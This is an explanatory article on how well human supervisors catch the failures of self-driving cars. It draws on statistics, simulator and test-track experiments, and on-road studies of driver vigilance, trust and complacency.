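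A car and its supervisor may struggle in the same situations. Fog and low sun hamper both people and cameras, and neither can see a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. Suppose that 90% of dangerous failures are easy to notice, such as drifting out of the lane, and the supervisor misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard to notice, and the supervisor misses half. Overall, the supervisor misses 5.9% of dangerous failures.

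Engineers will probably fix the easy failures first, since those are the ones that supervisors report. Once they have fixed them all, the software fails a tenth as often, but the supervisor, though no less attentive, now misses 50% of the remaining failures. Crashes fall by only about 15%, while anyone using the old average miss rate would have predicted a tenfold reduction.

In this version of the example, the pair at least becomes slightly safer. Removing failures can make the pair less safe only if the supervisor gets worse at catching the kinds that remain.

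The formula also leaves out crashes that supervisors cause. A supervisor may brake needlessly and get hit from behind, or take over for a good reason and steer the wrong way. If supervisors intervened needlessly once in 1,000 miles, and one such intervention in 1,000 caused a crash, they would add one crash per million miles. That addition hardly matters while the car crashes every 50,000 miles. In the last row of the table, where the car crashes once in 1.25 million miles, it would more than double the total.

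### Waiting for a failure

Hours measure a supervisor's experience better than miles do, because attention wears down with time. At 25 mph, one dangerous failure per 10,000 miles is one every 400 hours. A safety driver who spent 40 hours a week on the road would meet one about every ten weeks. The Chinese safety drivers who worked for an hour at a stretch would meet one in about every 400 stretches.

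The intervals between failures are also uneven. If failures occur at random, there is a 37% chance that 400 hours will pass without one and a 5% chance that 1,200 hours will. Some drivers will therefore go more than half a year without a dangerous failure, even though the software would crash every 10,000 miles on average if unsupervised. Their experience will give them good reason to believe, wrongly, that the software is safe.

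Their employer would see failures far more often than any one driver does. A hundred such drivers, each spending 2,000 hours a year on the road, would cover five million miles and meet 500 dangerous failures. That is five a year for each driver, but about two every working day for the company. Engineers who read the reports would think of the software as something that keeps going wrong.

Real software reached intervals about this long some years ago. Liu and Feng's draft gives a disengagement rate of around 2 per 100,000 miles, based on reports filed in California for 2021. At 25 mph, that is one every 2,000 hours, or about one per working year. Disengagements are only a rough guide to dangerous failures, because many of them do not prevent anything.

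### How long it takes to check a supervisor

Suppose a company claims that its safety drivers miss fewer than 1% of dangerous failures. The simplest way to test the claim is to count how many failures in a row they catch. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching n failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. If the drivers catch 299 failures in a row, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

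Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a limit of 1% takes about 300 trials. Kalra and Paddock give the exact formula

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

where C is the confidence required and R is the success rate to demonstrate, here 0.95 and 0.99.

If a dangerous failure occurs once every 10,000 miles, encountering 300 takes 3 million miles, or 120,000 hours at 25 mph. Sixty drivers would need a year at 2,000 hours each. The result would apply only to the 60 drivers' average, and a few of them might regularly doze. Testing one driver to this standard would take 60 years. If the drivers missed a single failure, they would need to catch about 170 more to support the same claim, and the missed one would already have caused a crash.

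Checking a supervisor against a looser standard takes much less driving. Fourteen successes in a row, which take 140,000 miles, are enough to show that the miss rate is below 20%. A company can therefore rule out very poor supervision fairly soon, but it can rarely confirm that its drivers are excellent.

Successes are hard to count because a takeover qualifies here only if the car would otherwise have crashed. Developers estimate this afterwards from the recorded data, as Kalra and Paddock note. If a company skipped that step and counted 300 takeovers as successes when only 30 were necessary, its evidence would support a miss rate below about 10%, not below 1%.

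The test also becomes harder as the software improves. Encountering 300 dangerous failures takes 30 million miles if one occurs every 100,000 miles, and 300 million miles if one occurs every million. Over that time, the company will change the software repeatedly, and drivers' trust in it will change too.

*Driving to Safety* made this kind of calculation well known, although Kalra and Paddock applied it to deaths and to cars without a supervisor. American drivers were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by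 test driving alone before selling them. In the same year, Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis as a benchmark. The taxis had about one critical crash, meaning a death or serious injury, in 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive at least three times as far to show that it was as safe.

At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in total. Waymo's fleet of some 4,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in under four months if it drove day and night, as RAND assumed, but would need ten years to cover 8.8 billion. Waymo's miles without staff aboard also provide direct evidence of the software's safety. When a safety driver is aboard, a long run without a death reflects the driver and software together, and does not show how safe either would be alone. *The Era of End-to-End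 Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls for evaluating the person and the automation together when judging Tesla's supervised driving system.

These calculations all assume that failures are random and independent and that the test miles resemble the miles to come. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that some software failures are neither random nor independent. A fault that appears only in floodwater will not show up in any number of dry miles, and will then affect every car in the fleet at once when it floods. The mileage figures are therefore lower limits.

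### Simulated dangers

Researchers usually address the mileage problem by making danger more frequent than it is on the road, which they can do in a computer simulation without hurting anyone. But if the simulated drivers behave like real ones, they seldom do anything dangerous, so most of the simulated time is wasted on uneventful driving.

Rare-event simulation gets round this, usually with a technique called importance sampling. If real drivers cut in dangerously once in 100,000 opportunities, the simulator might make them do it once in 100 and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated crash rate stays the same on average, but takes far fewer simulated miles to obtain. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues applied the technique to a simulated highway and found dangerous events 2 to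 20 times as fast as by plain simulation.

Liu and colleagues have since applied it to a whole simulated town. At each moment, their simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash, based on how often drivers make each manoeuvre and how likely that manoeuvre is to end in a collision. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent while the others drive normally. In *Part II* of the study (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they tested Autoware, a free driving system that many researchers use, in a virtual copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track.

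Over about 3,500 simulated laps, the car had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. A safety driver in such a car would have to prevent a crash about every 13 hours, and would probably have little trouble staying alert. The simulation also exposed a fault nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, the car planned a new path and got stuck. The developers fixed the fault.

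Rare-event simulation can therefore estimate the first factor in the formula, the rate of dangerous failures. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Liu and colleagues report that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, against 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. They had adjusted the frequency of the simulated drivers' errors to match real crash statistics, so the close match is weaker evidence of realism than it looks. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that rare-event simulation commonly relies on simplified models, which can make it less realistic.

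Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users instead of having it detect them with its own sensors. The test therefore could not reveal failures of perception, such as mistaking a closed lane for an open one. They acknowledge this and suggest simulating the sensors as well. But a simulator contains only what its makers put into it or what their data recorded, and edge cases are often missing from both.

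### Staged dangers

Testers can also stage hazards on a closed track. Liu and colleagues sent a Tesla running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software towards a dummy car that turned across its path and a child-sized dummy that crossed the road away from a crosswalk. They ran each hazard five times, varying the difficulty, and the Tesla passed all ten runs.

By the formula above, ten successes in ten runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in such runs is below 26%. Liu and colleagues did not intend the runs as a comprehensive test. In their larger simulated version, they ran 33 to 99 cases for each of 14 skills, and Autoware passed six of the 14. Staged tests are good at exposing such weaknesses but less good at showing that none remain. Koopman and colleagues write that a system that passes is only "free of the bugs that the test suite knows how to find".

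In principle the same approach would work for supervisors. An experimenter could make the software fail on purpose once an hour and collect 300 failures in 300 hours of driving instead of 120,000. But failures would then be 400 times as frequent as on the road in the earlier example, and the participants would soon learn to expect them.

Importance sampling cannot correct for this. It works for driving software because a given version would react to a car cutting in much the same way even if cars cut in 1,000 times less often, so the researchers only have to adjust the count. But a person who meets a failure every hour supervises differently from one who meets a failure every ten weeks. To measure the miss rate at one failure in 400 hours, an experimenter would have to keep each participant driving for hundreds of hours, or measure the rate with more frequent failures and guess how much higher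 it is when they are rarer.

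## Experiments in simulators and on test tracks

Experiments on supervision are too short to reproduce the long waits between failures that safety drivers face. But experimenters know when each failure occurs, so they can count the ones that people miss. They can also change one condition at a time and see whether people miss more failures.

### Forty minutes of watching

Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, psychologists at Texas Tech University, tested whether the decline that Mackworth measured with his clock also affects people in automated cars. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They rated the task as demanding and stressful.

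In a follow-up published in 2019, the same researchers tested 60 licensed drivers, all students, with an average age of about 20. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog, passing other cars that had stopped at intersections. Participants had to press a button whenever one of these cars stuck out about 38 centimetres into their lane. Each car was in view for a third of a second, and about one in 19 stuck out.

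According to Rice University, which DeLucia had since joined, drivers detected at best close to 88% of the dangerous cars in the first ten minutes. Accuracy then fell by 7% to 21% over the drive. Most of the loss came between the first ten minutes and the second, much as it did with Mackworth's clock. In KTTZ's *Studying the Safety of Self-Driving Cars*, Greenlee put the drop across this line of research at 10% to 40%, from a starting accuracy of 80% or 90%.

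The researchers also varied how hard the task was. Some participants passed a stopped car every two seconds and others every four. The cars alternated between the left and right of the road for some participants and appeared on a random side for others. Participants detected fewer dangerous cars when the cars came more often and when they could not predict the side. Greenlee and his colleagues concluded that overload, not boredom, causes the decline.

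The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. Participants detected fewer dangerous cars from the start in the harder versions of the task. If overload caused the decline over time, detection should also have fallen faster in those versions, but it did not reliably do so, though the experiment may have been too small to show a difference. Over time, participants became worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones and more reluctant to press the button. The reluctance may come from the experiment's design, because dangerous cars were about twice as common in the practice drive and participants had to adjust to seeing fewer. That adjustment cannot explain why they became worse at telling the cars apart. Earlier research found such a loss mainly in very demanding tasks, and this task was very demanding because participants had to judge each car in a third of a second.

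Participants rated the easy and hard versions as about equally demanding but performed worse in the hard ones. Supervisors may therefore not notice when the task has become too demanding for them.

A long, foggy road could also dull the attention of someone who is driving. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared manual and automated driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. According to the summary in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), people who drove the simulated car themselves performed steadily over time, while people in the automated car raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars. The extra false alarms point to a real loss of sensitivity, not just a stricter criterion for reporting hazards.

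The two modes differed in how detection declined over time, but overall detection did not differ significantly between them. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, and add that pressing a button is not the same as responding to a hazard by driving. A supervisor also has to judge whether the car will cope, which these participants did not have to do because they knew the car could not detect the hazards.

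### Missing hazards because they are rare

Signal detection theory predicts that even a fresh and attentive person will miss more dangers when dangers are rarer. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) tested this in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* by showing dashcam clips, each a third of a second long, to licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 recruited online. Participants judged whether each clip contained a hazard, meaning something that would require a response from a driver, and then learned whether they were right. Clips with a hazard ended just before the driver who filmed them reacted.

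In the first experiment, 16 people each completed two sessions on different days. Hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and in 4% in the other. Participants missed 18% of the hazards when they were common and 40% when they were rare. They also raised false alarms on fewer of the harmless clips when hazards were rare (1.4%, compared with 8.6%). They could distinguish hazards from harmless clips about equally well in both sessions, but they needed stronger evidence to report a hazard when hazards were rare.

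According to the formula for the best criterion, someone with the participants' measured sensitivity of 2.53 who wanted to make as few errors as possible would have missed about half of the rare hazards. The participants missed fewer than that, so their misses were not due to carelessness.

In another experiment, participants missed 37% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of the clips, and 57% when they appeared in 1%. The 57% figure is rough because that session included only five hazards per person. The researchers warned half of the participants beforehand that people often overlook rare events and told them to look out for the rare hazards, but the warning made no detectable difference.

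Kosovicheva and colleagues also let participants correct each answer, to check whether they were pressing the "no hazard" button out of habit. Participants still missed 34% of hazards when hazards were rare, against 18% when they were more common.

Feedback affected misses more than the warning did. When participants no longer learned after each clip whether they had been right, they missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they were told only about the hazards they had missed, they missed 26% of rare hazards and 16% of common ones. Without feedback, people may not learn how rare hazards are and so may not become more reluctant to report them. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers on real roads generate much of their own feedback, for example by noticing that they did not need to brake. None of the experiments reproduced the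 uneven feedback of supervisors, who notice needless takeovers far more often than missed dangers.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same data with 48 other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. People missed the most dangerous hazards less often than the milder ones, but they still missed those in the most dangerous quarter at least twice as often when hazards were rare as when hazards were common. The effect on these hazards was much smaller in the experiment that let people correct their answers, so some of the misses were probably slips of the finger. In a car, there may be no time to correct a slip.

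The effect also appears when people have longer to look. *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a simulator experiment in which 40 adults looked out for motorcycles and buses. Half met many motorcycles and few buses, and the other half met the reverse. Kosovicheva and colleagues report that the drivers were slower to detect whichever vehicle was rare.

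The clip experiments bear on whether better software can make a supervised car less safe. When hazards appeared in 4% of clips instead of 50%, the miss rate roughly doubled, but the number of missed hazards fell from about 91 to 16 per 1,000 clips. Between 10% and 1%, it fell from about 37 to 6. Rarity alone therefore did not cancel out the benefit of having fewer hazards, which agrees with the earlier calculation for an ideal watcher. But these participants had no car to rely on, so overtrust could not affect their results.

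### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Drivers expected too much of the car on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden, where researchers at Volvo Cars tested 106 people in three experiments (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*). In two of the experiments, the car drove for 30 minutes without trouble and then headed for an obstacle. Of the 76 drivers in those two experiments, 21 crashed into the obstacle while looking at it.

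In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. The Volvo followed another car at a constant distance, at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front suddenly left the lane and revealed either a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car, about 60 metres and three seconds ahead. The obstacle had been briefly visible from the top of a rise about eight seconds earlier. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

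The researchers told all 76 drivers to supervise the car continuously and to intervene whenever necessary, and they named objects in the lane as something that might require it. Sixty of the drivers received classroom training, and the other 16 received written instructions. Anyone who looked away from the road for too long received a reminder. Victor and colleagues report that the reminders kept people's eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel.

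The 21 crashes amount to a miss rate of 28%. With so few drivers, the true rate for similar drivers in this situation could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. Still, the 28% is a measured miss rate for a failure without warning, unlike the invented figures used earlier to calculate how often a supervised car would crash.

Pipkorn and colleagues used video of the last 13.5 seconds to note when each driver first seemed surprised, touched the wheel, steered or braked. Drivers who crashed reacted later than the others. A third of them never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to act.

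All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the obstacle. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it and drivers with low trust 1.9 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. The other 25 drivers with high trust avoided the obstacle, so trust alone does not explain the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues also point out that people rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed.

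Attention before the obstacle appeared also seems to have played a part. An earlier analysis of the same drivers, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Nearly everyone was looking ahead in the last two seconds, but a record of the whole drive might have identified many of the drivers at risk.

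Carmakers often require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel as a sign that they are ready. In these experiments, doing so neither reduced crashes nor led to earlier steering. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Pipkorn and colleagues think holding the wheel may still help when the car steers wrongly, because a driver may resist the movement by reflex. Lee and colleagues cite a recent study in which drivers reacted faster to failures without warning when their hands were on the wheel. Holding the wheel may thus help people who already know what to do, but it did not make the Gothenburg drivers aware that the car was not going to brake.

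The type of obstacle hardly mattered either. Drivers hit the dummy car in eight of 30 cases (27%) and the bag in 13 of 46 (28%), so the crashes did not happen only because drivers decided the garbage bag was harmless.

A more serious objection is that participants may have thought the researchers would never let them crash, since there was no other traffic and an experimenter sat in the back. If so, 28% is too high an estimate for real roads. But other conditions may have lowered the figure: the drivers had received instructions about this kind of obstacle shortly beforehand, they knew that researchers were watching them, and the car had been driving for only half an hour. Someone whose car has driven well for months has more reason to wait for it to brake.

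### What drivers hear about the car

If expectations affect whether people intervene, what people hear about a car before they drive it should matter. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested this for the American road safety agency, NHTSA, in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*. They recruited 96 people aged 24 to 54 around Blacksburg, Virginia, for sessions of about four hours.

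The researchers modified an Infiniti so that its lane keeping worked either well or less well. They then trained participants to expect either a capable system or a limited one, regardless of which system they got. Participants drove on public roads and then on a closed track, the Virginia Smart Road, where they sometimes texted or watched a video while the car drove. Halfway through the track session, either the car began to leave its lane, or a vehicle ahead moved away to reveal a slow one. A safety driver sat in the back with a second steering wheel.

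People who had heard that the system was capable took their hands off the wheel more often on public roads, whether or not it actually was. But neither the training nor the quality of the system measurably affected how quickly people responded to the surprise. The drivers were divided among four combinations of training and system and two kinds of surprise, so each group had about 12 people, too few to detect a modest difference.

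When the slow vehicle appeared, several drivers did not brake and let the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead, slow them down. These drivers came from every group, including the one told to expect little from a limited system. This resembles what happened in Gothenburg, but waiting was more reasonable here because the car did have a system for slowing behind other vehicles.

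After the surprise, people kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, and paid less attention to the video and the texting. Their stated trust in the system did not change significantly. A single failure can therefore make people supervise more carefully, at least for the rest of the session, even if they say they trust the car as much as before. This also means that only the first failure in an experiment shows how people behave when they are not expecting one.

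### When the car asks for help

Far more experiments have studied cars that warn the driver. When a Level 3 car approaches its limits, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message telling the driver to resume control. Researchers measure the takeover time, from the request or the appearance of a hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The time budget is the time before the car reaches its limit, for example before it would hit a broken-down vehicle.

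Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies containing 520 average takeover times. The averages vary widely. In one study, people braked 0.87 seconds after a red stop sign appeared. In another, people given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds to resume control.

Zhang and colleagues found that people take over faster when the situation is urgent and when they have already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They are slower if they are holding a phone or another device, or doing something that requires looking away from the road. They take over faster when alerted by a sound or vibration than when they get a purely visual request or none. Age has no consistent effect.

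Takeover time partly reflects how long drivers choose to take. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review in which drivers with a time budget of three seconds took over after 1.1 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.0 seconds. The extra time probably helped, since another review they cite linked longer budgets to slower but better takeovers. According to that review, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate. The drivers in Gothenburg had about three seconds once the obstacle reappeared, but they were already supposed to be watching the road.

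A driver who takes over quickly may still do it badly, for instance by steering into the next lane without looking. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, stress in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that they studied only how quickly drivers took over. They also warn that collisions come from unusually slow drivers, and that an average hides them. In their data, conditions with a longer average takeover time also had a wider spread of times.

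*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) examined how well people take over. According to Shi and Bengler (2022), it covered only Level 3 driving and tested whether performance depends on the time budget, what else the driver is doing, and the information the car provides. It confirmed that the time budget matters. But no single budget suits everyone. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2025 review of 100 articles, describes large differences between drivers in takeover time. A budget that is too short is dangerous, and one that is too long can make drivers less alert.

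These results are useful to the designers of Level 3 cars, but they are little help in predicting how a safety driver will handle a failure that comes without a warning. Drivers who get a takeover request learn from it that something is wrong, that the car will not deal with it, and that they must act now. The drivers in Gothenburg had to work all of that out for themselves, and many who saw the obstacle did not realise that they needed to act.

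The available comparisons suggest that people take over much faster when the car alerts them. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with takeover times about 65% shorter. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, another review, also lists failures without warning among the main influences on takeover time.

Even that comparison probably understates the difference, because someone who never takes over has no takeover time and is left out of the average. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed in Gothenburg neither steered nor braked, so an average of those who did respond would overstate the group's performance.

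Participants in takeover experiments also usually know that something will happen. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much this matters. In one experiment, every video contained a hazard, and people responded on average 0.28 seconds after a sound marked its onset. In a second, only half of the videos contained one, and the average response with the same kind of sound took 1.67 seconds. The experiments differed in other ways too, but certainty that a hazard is coming probably accounts for much of the gap.

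### Hands-off driving and where people look

Recent simulator studies have again examined supervision without a warning. Lee and colleagues tested 48 regular drivers aged 25 to 63 at the University of Leeds, in a real Jaguar inside a moving dome. Each person made four trips along a city street at 30 mph. They drove one trip in daylight and one in the dark, and supervised the car with their hands off the wheel for one trip in each condition. Every trip included six situations involving pedestrians or an oncoming car that was about to turn. The pedestrian or car moved into their path in half of these and stopped in time in the rest.

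Most participants reacted before a possible hazard became a real one when they drove themselves, but they tended to react only afterwards when the car was driving. Lee and colleagues had told them that the car could not detect any hazards, so they had no reason to expect it to brake. Supervisors therefore seem to act late even when they know the car's limits. One explanation is that drivers make small adjustments all the time, while supervisors must deliberately decide to intervene. The instructions may also have contributed, because Lee and colleagues asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible. Safety drivers whose employers discourage early takeovers are in a similar position.

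Participants in Leeds noticed hazards earlier in daylight than in the dark, but they did not respond significantly faster. In Gothenburg, too, seeing a hazard sooner did not necessarily mean acting on it sooner.

Supervisors also spend some of their spare attention on things unrelated to driving. Jalal Eddine and colleagues had 27 people take two ten-minute trips on a simulated highway, driving on one and supervising on the other. Ten billboards with company logos stood along each route. People looked at more billboards while supervising, and recognised more of them in a surprise memory test afterwards. The researchers think this could make it harder to supervise the car, though they did not test whether it led anyone to miss a hazard.

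Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, found that the car's own display can attract attention in the same way. They tracked the gaze of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator with a tablet that showed the type of road, upcoming events and how well the car perceived its surroundings. The participants had no other task to distract them. They looked mainly at the road while driving, but looked at the tablet for long periods while the car drove. A screen that explains what the car is doing may help a supervisor predict what it will do, but looking at the screen takes the supervisor's eyes off the road.

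Studies disagree about how much supervising an automated car changes drivers' workload and behaviour. In their meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some researchers find an unsuitable level of mental workload in automated cars, while others find about the same workload as in ordinary driving. Results on how often people look away from the road are also mixed.

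The choice of hazard may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had people in a simulator take over because of either a pedestrian or a crash on the road ahead, while they did nothing else, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The type of hazard had the largest effect, and the conversation and memory task made much less difference to how people drove. They responded faster and more steadily to the crash, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more. A miss rate measured with one hazard may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another, especially in edge cases.

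### From the laboratory to the road

These experiments differ from real supervision most in how often failures occur. In the slower version of the 2019 Texas Tech study, a dangerous car appeared every 75 seconds on average, about 20,000 times as often as in the earlier example of one failure in 400 hours. Even the Gothenburg drivers, who met a single obstacle, met it after half an hour, about 800 times sooner than in that example. People miss more hazards as hazards become rarer, so this difference probably biases the measured miss rates downward.

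Sessions were also short. In Gothenburg, many people came to trust the car within half an hour, but a session of that length can't show how trust develops over months or what happens in the seventh hour of a shift. Short experiments are much better suited to studying the vigilance decrement than complacency.

People may take hazards less seriously in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, or they may try harder because they know that someone is measuring them. One of the Texas Tech researchers told KTTZ that participants typically behave much as they would in real life, "if not better". Cabrall's review of drivers' tasks found that instructions and conditions in simulators differed greatly from those on real roads, which may explain different results even if the simulator itself has no effect.

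The participants were mostly students, local volunteers and people recruited online, not trained safety drivers. In Gothenburg and Virginia, safety drivers sat in the back seat to protect the participants, and the researchers did not test them. Professionals should do better in some ways, because companies select them for experience, they know the software's common faults, and supervising is their job. But they also spend far longer with the car than any volunteer, which gives complacency more time to develop. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

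## Observation and interviews: how supervisors behave on public roads

Volunteers in an experiment know that something has been planned for them, so researchers have also filmed drivers for weeks or months to see how they supervise on ordinary journeys. Others have interviewed safety drivers about their work.

### Google's commuters

In 2013, Google's self-driving car project hoped to quickly bring to market a car that would drive itself on highways and call on its owner in difficult situations. To test the idea, it gave the technology to a handful of employees with long highway commutes. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, the employees could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert and keep their eyes on the road. They knew cameras were filming them and Google would take the car away if they broke the rules.

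Test users still broke the rules. Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature* describes them napping, putting on makeup and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports that a couple of days after the nap, Google decided to work only on cars that would never need a person to step in. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of the project, said the drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Business Insider quotes him as saying the system was so advanced that people became "too comfortable, too quickly".

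Neither the cameras nor the threat of losing the car kept these drivers attentive. But a handful of commuters is too small a sample to show how common such behaviour is, and Krafcik had a commercial reason to tell the story, since Waymo's rivals were selling cars that do rely on the driver. The decision also applied only to the finished product. Waymo still relies on safety drivers as the fallback in its test cars, where the software is least proven.

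### Getting used to the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has measured how such habits develop. In a trial reported in 2020, volunteers drove a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for a month. The Volvo had Pilot Assist, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The Evoque had only adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance but does not steer.

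After a month with Pilot Assist, which steers as well as controlling speed, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the beginning, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Behavior changed less among drivers of the Evoque, which had cruise control but did not steer. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that they looked at or picked up their phones more often with cruise control on, and increasingly so as they grew familiar with it. But they did not text more, and they were no more likely to let go of the wheel than in manual driving.

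A later study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), did not find the same trend in every group. It used video of 29 people who drove the Volvo for four weeks, in groups of 10, 10 and 9. It compared how often drivers did something else with their eyes and hands, or took both hands off the wheel, in the first two weeks and the last two. The third group was about as likely to do other things in the second half of the month as in the first. But according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, those drivers were distracted for more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on. The software differed between the groups, but IIHS could not say whether that explained the differences in behaviour.

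In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that they drove over 19,300 km (about 12,000 miles) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

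Over the month, the drivers answered the reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate. They also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, so they triggered more reminders. Their faster responses therefore did not mean that they were paying more attention. The researchers are hopeful that if people learn exactly what a system demands, a system that demands more attention should get more.

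These studies measured how attentive drivers were, but not how much danger their lapses caused. Drivers may use their phones mainly on empty, straight roads, where a few seconds' inattention seldom matters. The figures also come from small groups of volunteers who all knew researchers were collecting data on them.

### Drivers who never missed

A much larger study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), reached a reassuring conclusion. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fitted cameras to Teslas and recorded what the driver, the car and the traffic were doing. According to an early report on the project, Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, 34 volunteer owners shared 22 cars. By the time of the paper, the drivers had covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them with Autopilot on.

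The researchers examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and classed 8,729 as "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people then reviewed the recordings, discussed each case until they agreed, and judged that the driver had acted in time in all of them.

Fridman and colleagues call this functional vigilance, the ability to notice critical signals and to choose when and where to drive and when to let the car drive. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations and divides them by type of response. The driver acted before the situation developed in 90.6% of them and reacted quickly to something already happening in 4.5%. The remaining 4.9% fell into neither group.

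Edward Niedermeyer attacked the study in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. The researchers had recruited owners partly through online forums, including one popular with Tesla investors, and Niedermeyer argues that such people would want to show how safely they could use Autopilot. He admits he is not neutral, having quarrelled with Fridman in public. But the researchers conceded that their drivers were unusually keen on technology, that none were teenagers, and that problems might appear over longer periods. Google's commuters suggest that people do not always behave well on camera, even when they have something to lose.

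A more serious problem is that the researchers chose the moments to examine by starting from occasions when Autopilot went off. If Autopilot made a mistake that the driver did not notice, and another road user made room, Autopilot stayed on and the mistake never entered the sample. A crash would probably have entered it, but there were none. The absence of crashes is weak evidence that the drivers were supervising well, because they had covered only about 112,500 miles with Autopilot, about a fifth of the average distance between reported crashes for American drivers.

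The drivers also got frequent practice, meeting a tricky situation at least once every 13 miles, or about every 13 minutes at highway speed. Fridman and colleagues suggest that Autopilot's imperfections may have helped to keep drivers vigilant, since they learned where it struggled. If so, the result may not hold as the software improves and needs less help.

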